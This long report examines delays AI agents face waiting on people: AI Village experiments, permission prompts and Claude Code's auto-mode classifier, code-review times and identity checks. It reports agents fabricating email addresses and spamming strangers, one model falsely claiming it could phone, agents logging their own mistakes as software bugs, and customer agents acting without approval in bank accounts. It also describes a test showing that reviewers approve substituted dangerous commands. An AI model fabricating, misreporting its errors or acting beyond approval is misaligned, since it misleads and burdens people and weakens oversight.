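In one project, AI agents had two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on people. They chose to study how far people trust recommendations from AI, and calculated that they needed 126 participants, but got only 39. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, requests for human helpers either timed out or achieved little. One helper posted the survey on a single Discord server instead of the eight the agents had chosen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent personal emails about the research to more than 25 professors at six leading American universities, with almost no result.

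Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that account, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. In the project's own version, *Research Robots*, Shoshannah Tekofsky writes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did most of the recruiting, first through an email campaign and then through a Twitter post, and that the agents had made up most of the email addresses. If the professors' addresses were among those, the lack of replies isn't evidence of how professors treat email from an agent. Even if 25 messages arrived and nobody responded, the true response rate could be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level.

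The agents also caused many of their own problems. They spent four days planning a study with 90 variations, far more than they could carry out, and logged their own mistakes as software bugs. Their most serious mistake was never building the step that would have assigned participants to different versions of the survey, which would have made the planned comparison impossible even with 126 responses. Sign-up checks also kept them off several forums. The 39 responses they did get were partly due to human advice. The organisers had reminded the agents that they could use Twitter, email and helpers, and Tekofsky reports that these worked best.

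The project's two charity fundraisers show that more capable agents do not necessarily get more responses. In 2025, four agents at a time, running for about two hours a day, raised $1,481 for one charity and $503 for another in 30 days (Tekofsky, *Season 1 Recap*). In 2026, newer models with a similar number of hours raised $510, although they built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to less interest from people. Donations in 2025 came mainly from viewers, who could talk to the agents in the chat and help them. By 2026, only agents could use the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

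The 2026 agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Tekofsky calls the project a field experiment that does not allow neat comparisons, and too much changed between the two years to say how much each cause contributed. But the agents clearly used their extra ability to produce material, while donations depended on how many people were paying attention.

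In June 2025 the agents were looking for someone to read their interactive story aloud in a San Francisco park. Larissa Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she saw a public post about the event the day before and offered to help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered within 15 minutes. When she did not reply straight away, the agents listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and, after 17 minutes, considered sending an urgent follow-up. That was a short wait, since even among Kooti's regular correspondents about two thirds of replies took longer than 15 minutes.

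Schiavo then sent three emails within 71 minutes, asking for instructions and the script. The agents were offline by then, because the project runs them for only part of the day. The slides reached her at 6:08 the next evening, nearly 29 hours after the first of those emails and 22 minutes before she was due in the park. The event went ahead with about 25 people. The operator's timetable caused the delay. Running the agents for longer, or having someone check their inbox, would have prevented it.

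### What shortens the wait

Writing to many people helps when any one of them can give the answer, as the earlier arithmetic showed. A public appeal can work in a similar way without personal messages. Schiavo was a curious stranger who volunteered after seeing the post, whereas an agent emailing a list has to guess who might be willing. Neither method helps when only one person knows the answer, as with the shop's wholesaler.

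A follow-up may move an old message up the recipient's list, and it may arrive when she is at her desk. It probably improves the chance of a reply less than a message to someone new would, because a person who ignored the first message may have already decided that it doesn't matter. A phone call bypasses the list, but only if the person is free to pick up at that moment. The AI Village agents could not make calls in 2025, though OpenAI's o3 repeatedly insisted to Schiavo that it could.

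Payment changes the priority of a request more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, recruited through the survey company Prolific and paid about £12 an hour. At that rate, 126 people talking for 14 minutes each, the typical length of the political conversations, would cost about £350 before Prolific's fees. The AI Village agents had no budget for this and relied on volunteers. For a task that any suitable adult can do, a few hundred pounds and an account with a survey company can replace weeks of asking for favours. Payment is less likely to persuade a busy official or professor, whose time is worth more and who may not be allowed to accept it.

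The same study tested whether AI systems persuade better than skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. AI changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence, both compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

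These results apply to people who were already in the conversation. The participants had signed up for paid studies, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded anyone who left before the conversation or failed a check that they were taking part seriously. Nobody had to notice a message from a stranger and decide to open it. The number of people who agree to a request is the number contacted, multiplied by the share who engage, multiplied by the share of those who agree. If an agent writes to 1,000 strangers, 2% engage and 10% of those agree, it gets two acceptances. If more persuasive messages tripled the share who agree, it would get six. Raising engagement to 25% instead would give 25.

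The AI's advantage over human debaters is of limited use in a first email. The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The researchers think the advantage comes from the number of factual claims the AI can fit into a conversation, and a recipient who never opens the email sees none of them. A better subject line or clearer request might get more messages read, but the experiments did not test that.

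Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is, so reach can matter more than skill. When they surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could not detect an effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. An agent that persuades someone to help should therefore not count on the same willingness months later.

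### Reactions to email from agents

The easiest way to get more replies is to send more messages, but recipients have begun to object. On Christmas Day 2025, the AI Village agents had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 found an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, and sent him a long thank-you note. Pike responded with a furious public post. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the project's logs, which listed similar messages to two other well-known programmers that morning.

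The agents had already sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks that autumn. Most contained errors or made-up details, and most of the addresses did not exist. Willison, a software developer, objected less to the mistakes than to the lack of human review. He argued that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, he had also criticised a University of Zurich team for posting AI-written arguments on a Reddit debating forum without telling its members.

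Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the AI Village, replied that the project had now instructed its agents not to send unsolicited email. He thought the messages had wasted very little time, but said that people had reacted more negatively than the team expected. The agents' own operator had therefore prohibited a way of contacting strangers that was already slow.

Recipients can also block an agent's messages with filters. A filter that deletes a message rules out even a late reply, and one that holds suspicious mail for a person to check adds a wait before the message reaches the recipient's queue. Hackenburg and colleagues expect digital platforms to tighten their checks as AI becomes more capable. They also cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive, but a filter or a busy reader can still use the label to discard the message unread.

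Filters that catch too little also cause problems. People answer a smaller share of their email on busy days, so a flood of messages from agents would probably lower the response rate for everyone, including people writing to each other. Agents that write on behalf of someone the recipient already knows should be affected least. The wholesaler has a reason to answer the shop owner's agent, since the shop is a customer, and is more likely to have the shop's address on a list of approved senders.

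## Permission prompts and code review

An agent waits most often for its own operator. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it shows a permission prompt before doing either and waits until the user approves or refuses, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Answering a prompt takes a few seconds, so the length of the wait depends almost entirely on whether anyone is at the screen. Suppose a task produces 30 prompts and the operator takes five seconds to answer each. If she watches the agent work, the prompts add two and a half minutes to the task. If she starts the task at 6 p.m. and goes home, the agent reaches the first prompt within a minute or so and waits about 15 hours, until she returns at 9 a.m. The other 29 prompts are still to come, and she can't answer them all at once because the agent's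 next step depends on the result of a command it has not yet run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a user who keeps the default prompts can't start a large task and walk away.

### Time with and without the user present

When the user is present, human activity takes up a modest share of the task time. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked 20 people to do 20 tasks each on ordinary websites with an agent's help. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves. They could pause the agent, take some steps themselves and hand control back. On the shared tasks, the agent was active for 93.1 seconds on average and the person for 23.9. On the self-chosen tasks, the averages were 71.7 and 13.8 seconds. If people had acted instantly,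 the average shared task would have taken 93 seconds instead of 117.

The human share may be larger, because these averages imply about 500 human steps across the 400 recorded tasks, while the paper reports 1,476 elsewhere. People stepped in to correct mistakes, add preferences they had not mentioned, and deal with things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and captchas. The study recorded time spent acting, and its users had sat down to do the task, so it cannot show what happens when an agent needs someone who has left.

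In everyday use, people are away much more. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the computing load that coding agents create, found that the gaps before the user's next message made up 92.3% of the length of coding sessions, the model's output 3.3% and the tools it runs 4.8%. If all of those gaps counted as waiting, the speed-up formula would limit the gain from even an infinitely fast agent to 8%. But the 92.3% figure greatly overstates how long projects wait for their users. Most sessions consist of a single request, and most of the idle time comes from sessions that people left open for hours or days, when they may already have had what they wanted.

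Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. It was 55 minutes in *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real users' coding sessions. Anthropic noted that the growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and trust, as well as the agent's ability, limited how long it worked.

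Not all of these stops concern permission. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of the times it had stopped on its own. It had stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in only 11%. Switching off permission prompts would therefore leave most of these questions in place. How often agents ask is less certain. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but in *SWE-chat* it asked in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%.

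An agent could also save its user's time by choosing better moments to ask. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a person was about to step in, partly from that person's style of working. Some participants rarely intervened, some took over and finished the task themselves, and others made brief corrections and handed control back. In a follow-up study, users rated an agent with these predictions 36.8% more useful, though better timing doesn't remove the wait for an answer when the user is away.

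### Approval in advance

Operators can avoid repeated permission prompts by approving actions in advance, which gives the agent standing access. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They had switched from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something went wrong. The agent no longer has to wait for them, but this form of oversight works only if they are watching and can still undo the mistake.

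By the summer, users were approving 97% of permission prompts and starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of plans, which describe a whole task before work begins. Approving one plan also keeps the agent waiting for much less time than approving 30 commands.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, since most commands are harmless. To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that checks each action automatically, blocked 89% of the same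 commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own files were at risk. The experiment also covered only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, the fall within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue, and it means a person can delay an agent dozens of times without providing much protection.

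Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026, under the name auto mode. In an update to the announcement dated 22 October, it extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps from the following week. The classifier lets most actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the manual prompts return. An agent working overnight can therefore still be left waiting until morning, but only if the classifier repeatedly blocks its actions.

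According to Anthropic, business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though people who adopted it early may have been more productive already. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight in this mode, and their pull requests are ready for review by morning. Its engineers no longer approve each step, but someone still has to review the pull requests.

### From submission to merge

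A pull request usually passes through automated tests first, which take minutes. It then sits in a queue until a reviewer opens it. She reads it and either approves it or asks for changes. If she asks for changes, the author reworks the code and sends it back, and it joins the queue again. For a pull request that needs $k$ rounds of review, with queue time $q_i$ and handling time $h_i$ in round $i$, and rework time $r_i$ after each round but the last, the total is

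$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{k}(q_i + h_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} r_i$$

The shop's freelance developer took 20 hours to start reviewing the pull request and ten minutes to read it. If she needs three rounds at that pace and a human author spends three hours on each of the two revisions, the total is 66 and a half hours. An agent that revises in five minutes finishes in 60 hours and 40 minutes. The agent would save far more time by getting the code right at the first attempt, since each review round takes over 20 hours.

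Published review times usually combine queue time, handling time and rework, because records seldom separate them. GitHub, the website where most public software projects handle pull requests, logs when someone opens, comments on, merges or closes one, but not when a reviewer starts reading it.

Most research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a GitHub dataset from *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025). It covers five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) examines a curated part of a later release, with 33,596 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in 2,807 fairly popular repositories. Of the pull requests that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening. Those that drew a review or a comment took a median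 of 2.2 hours to merge.

Six minutes is enough for a short test run and a click, but hardly for somebody to notice a request, open it and read it, given that METR's maintainers spent 3.5 minutes on average just grading a change already in front of them. Even the 2.2 hours may not reflect human review, because Russo counted comments by bots and by the pull request's own author.

### Comparing agents with people

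Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests with 6,628 human ones from the same group of popular repositories. The table gives the median time from opening to decision and the share still undecided when data collection ended in June 2025.

| Author | Accepted | Median time to acceptance | Median time to rejection | No decision yet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 76.8% | 3.9 h | 27.6 h | 7.1% |
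| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 h | 2.4 h | 13.4% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 h | 93.9 h | 2.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 h | 4.6 h | 29.7% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 h | 1.1 h | 27.1% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 h | 1.8 h | 14.8% |

Acceptance times vary more between agents than they do between agents in general and people. Accepted Codex pull requests merged 13 times as fast as human ones, while Copilot's took more than four times as long. Times for Cursor and Claude Code, with 144 and 101 pull requests, did not differ significantly from human times. Copilot opens its pull requests before finishing the code, but this barely affects the comparison because it finished half of its jobs within 13 minutes.

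Later studies also differ in their results. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, used the larger set of 33,596 pull requests and found median times of under an hour for Codex, nine hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot, with accepted and rejected requests combined. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected longer project histories and found that agents' pull requests merged several times faster than people's. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in Python projects, and found that most differences in size, review and time taken were small in practice.

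Inside one company, AI-written pull requests took longer than others, the reverse of the public figures. He et al. compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company mandated doubling output with AI, the AI-written ones took 22% longer overall and 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They also drew about 9% more human comments. This is better evidence about review time than the public figures, which compare different people working under different rules.

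### What the merge times leave out

Many of the fastest merges probably involved no wait for another person. In the repositories where Russo compared agents with people, project owners or members launched 43.8% of the agent pull requests but wrote only 27.8% of the human ones. A project owner who runs Codex can read the code before opening the pull request and merge it herself a minute later, so the measured time to merge excludes her review. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agent pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the code. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

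Some merges involved no person, because projects can let a bot merge whatever passes the tests. GitHub's records don't reliably distinguish these merges from human decisions. Russo found that 9.6% of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes without a recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of those written by people.

In Li and colleagues' data, 75.3% of human pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 58.2% of agents' requests. Missing review alone therefore cannot explain why Codex was faster than people. A median over all merged requests mostly describes merges in which nobody left a review, so it is a poor guide to how long a review takes.

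The kind of work also matters. Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests but only 7.8% of people's, and a mistake in a manual is less dangerous than one in a payment system. Li and colleagues also found that agents' changes altered the structure of the code less often. But agents' changes can be as large as people's, or larger. In Russo's comparison, the median change touched three files whether an agent or a person had written it, and the agents changed somewhat more lines. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median was 66 lines for AI-written changes and 41 for the rest.

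The largest omission from medians of completed requests is requests that were still open when data collection ended. These made up 6.9% of the set of 33,596. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) found in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* that 8.9% of the 8,106 requests that fixed bugs were still open, and 21.8% of Copilot's. In the table above, only about 70% of Copilot's requests had a decision. If the remaining 30% all took longer than the completed ones, the median time for all requests would be the 71st percentile of the completed times. Some of the open requests were new, so the true median lies between the 50th and 71st percentiles of the completed times.

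Unequal observation periods can distort comparisons in the same way. AIDev's records for agents end on 30 July 2025, hours after the last pull request opened. Russo downloaded the human records in June 2026, so human requests had almost a year longer to reach a decision, and slow ones were more likely to be recorded as resolved. When he applied the same cut-off date to both groups, 8.1% of the resolved human requests became unresolved.

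### Review load at one company

At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose faster than reviewers' available time. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer was producing 1.8 times as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by humans fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by automated AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster.

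Human reviewers may have had more work, even though they reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. If these figures apply to the same months, that share fell from 89% to 68% while pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times the earlier number, so the number of human-reviewed pull requests per developer rose by nearly 40%.

Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that merged stayed stable, and AI-written ones merged at the same rate as others despite being larger. Reverts, in which a team undoes an earlier change, rose 1.4 times per developer, a smaller increase than in total pull requests. But He and colleagues warn that a stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review becomes lenient or automated, because the standard for merging has changed. Reverts are also a limited measure, since a team reverts only the faults it notices, and it may notice fewer if fewer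 people read the code.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Reviewers examined AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it came from a few very productive people rather than from AI use in general. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30% among contributors the study calls "fleet operators". In repositories active throughout the period, it fell less, to a median of 40%. Human comments per thousand lines of code declined for every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI, which suggests that reviewers were paying less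 attention to pull requests in general.

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in their sample of public projects. The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the steady rate for human pull requests. They interpret this as an early willingness to merge unchecked code that gave way to ordinary review. They acknowledge that the result depends on how independent review is defined. Agents' code gets more of it than people's code if the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author.

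That definition matters more for waiting times than for the statistics. A developer can usefully check her own agent's code whenever she likes, without taking a colleague's time, so her project waits only if she is away. A second reviewer adds another person's queue, where competing priorities cause long delays.

### When a reviewer refuses

A reviewer who refuses a change can ask for another version or close the pull request for good. Requests for another version are uncommon among changes that are eventually merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines 364 merged agent pull requests from popular projects and finds no sign of feedback followed by changes in 288 of them (79.1%). In 28, the agent revised its code after a reviewer's comments, and in another 28 the reviewer corrected the code herself. Correcting the code takes the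 reviewer more time but avoids another round in the queue.

Whether rework succeeds depends mostly on what the reviewers object to. Nachuma and Zibran examined 60 agent pull requests, half of them merged. In 32 cases, reviewers gave concrete instructions and the agent followed up on them, and 30 of these merged. In ten cases, the reviewers disagreed with the design, and none merged. The sample was partly hand-picked, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but they fit the paper's statistical analysis, in which additional revisions alone did not make a merge more likely. In a pull request to Microsoft's Azure CloudShell, for example, the agent responded to the reviewers with repeated automated commits, but the tests kept failing and a maintainer eventually closed it.

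Many rejections have little to do with the code. Peralta and colleagues also examined 353 rejected pull requests. Only 35.7% had a visible technical failure, such as a failed test or a comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, and 33.1% had no visible reason. An agent that gets no explanation can't tell whether to revise its code, try another project or give up.

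Delay can lead to rejection. Alam and colleagues examined 326 bug fixes that projects had closed without merging. The most common reason, in 22.1% of cases, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Another 9.2% were closed automatically after long inactivity, 5.5% after an unfinished review, and 4.6% without any review although the agent had requested one. These four causes account for about two fifths of the failures. Devin submitted 27 of the 30 fixes closed for inactivity, so such closures may depend on whether the agent or its user returns to respond.

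An agent with no further instructions can respond to a refusal by opening a new pull request or continuing to argue. Both take the agent almost no effort and use more of the maintainer's time. Open-source licences generally let anyone copy a project and run a changed version, so an agent that only needs to run its own code can do so immediately, without the maintainer's agreement. The refusal still keeps that code out of the official version, which other people install and trust.

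### Where review still takes time

How long an agent waits depends heavily on which project receives its code. Russo measured this by splitting the variation in waiting times, on a logarithmic scale, into differences between repositories, $\tau^2$, and differences among pull requests in the same repository, $\sigma^2$. The repository's share of the total is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

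In 280 repositories that had received pull requests from both agents and people, the variance between repositories ($\tau^2$) was 1.09 for agents and 0.62 for people, and the variance within repositories ($\sigma^2$) was 2.53 for agents and 3.00 for people. The repository therefore accounted for 30% of the variation for agents and 17% for people. Where waits run to several hours, an agent's request typically takes about 2.8 times as long in a slow repository (one standard deviation above the average) as in an average one, and a person's takes about 2.2 times as long. Part of the difference between agents and people may arise before review starts, since the size of agents' changes also varied more between repositories than the size of people's.

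Official rules explain little of this. Only seven of 316 repositories had a stated policy on agents' contributions in force when one arrived. Who may merge, and whether someone else must approve the change, probably matter more. If the operator owns the project, or has given her agent permission to merge, review can take minutes or not happen at all. Requiring somebody else's approval still causes a real delay, because that person has other work and may object to the whole idea.

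One finding does not fit this account. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs merged faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. If that holds generally, outsiders' code does not always get a careful review. However, these contributors may have taken on simpler tasks, a possibility the paper leaves for later research.

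These datasets provide little evidence about how projects treat agents whose operators they don't know. People with no formal connection to the project launched only 3.7% of the agent pull requests that Russo compared with human ones, and he could not identify who launched another 20%. The six-minute merges come largely from agents working for people who already belonged to the project. An agent without such a sponsor will probably have to wait until a maintainer has time to review a stranger's code, and it may never get an answer.

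## Opening accounts and passing identity checks

Banks, payment companies and cloud providers want strangers as customers, so they use a fixed procedure to decide whom to accept. Software carries out most of it in seconds, but applicants have to wait when the software can't settle a case and a member of staff has to review it. An applicant with no legal identity, such as an AI agent, may be refused however long it waits.

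### The steps of opening an account

The shop owner who wants to take deposits online may go through six steps before she can fully use her payment account. Providers combine these steps differently, and many online services require only the first.

| Step | What the provider wants to know | Who usually decides | What causes a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact verification | Does the applicant control this email address or phone? | Software, in seconds | Very little |
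| Identity document | Is the document genuine, and does it match the application? | Software, in seconds or minutes | Blurred, expired or unusual documents |
| Liveness test | Is a living person present who matches the photograph? | Software, in seconds | Failed comparisons |
| Sanctions and risk screening | Is this person or business prohibited or risky? | Software, in seconds | Possible matches |
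| Manual review | What should happen to unclear cases? | A member of staff | Every case the software could not settle |
| Spending limits | How much may a new customer spend or receive? | A preset rule | Requests for a higher limit |

An agent with its own mailbox can complete the first step without help. The next two require the shop owner's passport and face, so the agent must wait until she is available, as it does with a permission prompt.

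The median approval time doesn't show how long applicants wait when staff review their cases. Suppose that software accepts 90% of applicants in five minutes and staff decide the remaining cases after two days. The median wait is five minutes, but the average is nearly five hours. An agent that plans around the median will be about two days late on one application in ten.

Screening creates a lot of work for staff because many innocent people share a name with somebody on a sanctions list. Suppose a provider gets 10,000 applications a month and the software flags 2% of them. If one analyst reviews the flagged cases, spends 20 minutes on each and has 140 hours a month, she is busy 48% of the time. By the earlier queue formula, the average case is decided 38 working minutes after it arrives. If agents make applying so easy that applications double, she is busy 95% of the time and the average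 case takes seven working hours.

A new account may be of little use at first. A provider that knows almost nothing about a customer can limit its losses by capping what the account may spend or receive. Some caps rise automatically after a record of prompt payment, while others rise only when the customer asks and an employee agrees. An agent that needs a large sum can therefore open an account within minutes and still wait weeks to use it fully.

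### Consumers and companies

A consumer can often open an account on a phone in minutes, because there is only one person to check and the documents are standard. Some slower cases have a legal deadline. In the European Union, a bank must open or refuse a basic payment account, a simple account for consumers, within ten business days of receiving a complete application. The deadline doesn't cover companies.

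Opening a corporate account often takes weeks or months. The bank has to establish that the company exists, what it does, where its money comes from and who ultimately owns it. It also checks each owner and director, and all of them must pass. If software had a 90% chance of clearing each person, independently of the others, it would clear all five people behind a company only 59% of the time. The other 41% of such companies would have to wait for staff, compared with 10% of individual applicants.

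Follow-up questions also cause much of the delay. A compliance officer who doesn't understand an ownership chart writes to the company, which may need a certificate from a foreign registry or a signature from a director who is travelling. Each question adds a wait for the company's answer and another in the bank's queue. An agent can help by sending a complete file the first time and answering questions immediately, but it can't produce the registry's certificate.

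### Waiting periods set by a rule

Google requires anyone who opened a personal developer account after 13 November 2023 to have at least 12 people test an Android app for 14 days in a row before applying to publish it. If the shop owner wanted an app as well as a website, her agent could write it in an afternoon, but she would have to wait at least two more weeks to release it.

Recruiting the testers adds to the wait, since they have to stay in the test for the whole period. This gate falls between the any-of and all-of types, because it requires 12 people but any 12 will do. If each tester has a 90% chance of staying, an agent that recruits exactly 12 has a 28% chance of keeping them all. With 16 recruits, the chance that at least 12 stay is 98%. Recruiting extra people makes a second two-week test less likely, but the agent still has to wait two weeks for the first one to finish.

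Accounts held by organisations are exempt from the test, but the applicant has to prove that the organisation exists. An operator with an older account can also skip the test.

### The Cloudflare–Stripe protocol

Until recently, an agent that had built a website usually needed a person to open the hosting account, enter a card number and copy a credential back to the agent. On 30 April 2026, the hosting company Cloudflare announced a protocol, designed with the payment company Stripe, that lets agents do almost all of these steps (Cloudflare, 2026).

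The shop owner first signs in to Stripe and asks her agent to put the stock page on a new web address. The agent then goes through three stages:

- **Discovery.** The agent requests a catalogue of available services and chooses, for example, hosting and a domain name.
- **Authorisation.** Stripe attests to the owner's identity. If her email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns a credential that the agent can use. If she already has an account, Cloudflare asks her to grant access to it.
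- **Payment.** Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, which Cloudflare can use to bill the owner. The agent never sees her card number.

By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, and the owner can raise the limit. This doesn't limit total spending, so an agent using ten providers could spend $1,000 a month without anyone raising a limit.

The owner still has to accept Cloudflare's terms of service. The agent also asks her for a payment method if her Stripe account has none, and for approval where necessary. Cloudflare says that once she has done this, an agent can go from having no account to running a website on its own domain without further human steps. The company's claim about its own product, which was in open beta at launch, rests on a demonstration rather than customer data.

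The protocol removes delay but still requires a legal identity. Stripe can attest only to the identity of someone who has signed in, and Cloudflare bills that person. An agent without an operator has nobody to accept the terms or pay. If the shop owner's agent misbehaves, both companies know whose account to suspend.

However, an agent that already works for a signed-in owner can now obtain new services she never considered. She approved the arrangement once, perhaps months earlier, and nobody has to review each new account within the limits. If the agent acts against her wishes, the spending cap and the records left with each provider therefore matter more than the sign-up check.

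Cloudflare has also opened the protocol to other platforms, so any service with signed-in users can take Stripe's role and request accounts for them. The attestation's reliability depends on how well the platform knows its users. A business that has checked its customers' identity documents can vouch for more than a forum that has only confirmed an email address.

### Faster checks at one bank, closed accounts at others

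Banks are also using agents to speed up their own identity checks. The payments news site The Paypers reports that the Swiss bank Incore, the technology company Kyndryl and Google Cloud have completed a trial in which several agents extracted customer data from documents, compared it with other records, scored the risk and prepared a file for compliance staff. The companies claim this could cut onboarding from months to days.

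That claim describes the system's potential, and it comes from the companies that built it, two of which sell such technology. They also report "up to" 99% accuracy in extracting data from documents. Even if every item were 99% reliable, a file with 100 independent items would be free of errors only 37% of the time, so somebody would still have to check it. Most of the time saved would come from copying less data and handing files between teams less often. The system would not shorten the delay when a customer takes three weeks to find a document.

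Large American banks moved in the opposite direction in autumn 2026. They were concerned about agents that customers bring with them, such as Meta's personal assistant Muse. Some customers had given these agents their passwords. Because those customers had already passed the bank's identity check, the agents could enter their accounts without waiting for anyone's approval.

According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said in mid-October that they block outside agents from acting in this way. Wells Fargo instead lets customers use agents at their own risk under revised terms effective 24 November, and treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America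 is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise. The bank wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

These policies differ in whether they make an agent wait. A block refuses the agent outright, while the approval step Bank of America prefers would work like a permission prompt. Wells Fargo's terms add no wait but leave the customer with the losses.

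Banks that block agents are also shifting the risk to customers. Under JPMorgan's terms from January 2027, everything an agent does counts as authorised by the customer who gave it access, so the customer would bear the loss if an agent got past the block. Citi's new terms hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, and PNC and Citizens have made similar changes.

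There is little public evidence of harm so far. Schwab was blocking ten to 20 attempts a week by agents to move client money, and its chief executive said there were not many. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* reported that Morgan Stanley had blocked outside agents without having seen a rogue one, according to a person familiar with the matter. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Madison Mills, who investigated the subject for Axios, described agents that appeared to act without the customer's approval, for instance by calling a bank with a complaint. But she said that the agents were not emptying accounts and were mostly following their users' instructions.

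The banks still have a good security argument, because a password gives an agent every permission the customer has. They also have a commercial motive. National Law Review cites an economist's warning that agents could move idle balances from accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. A $10,000 balance would then earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10. One estimate puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year.

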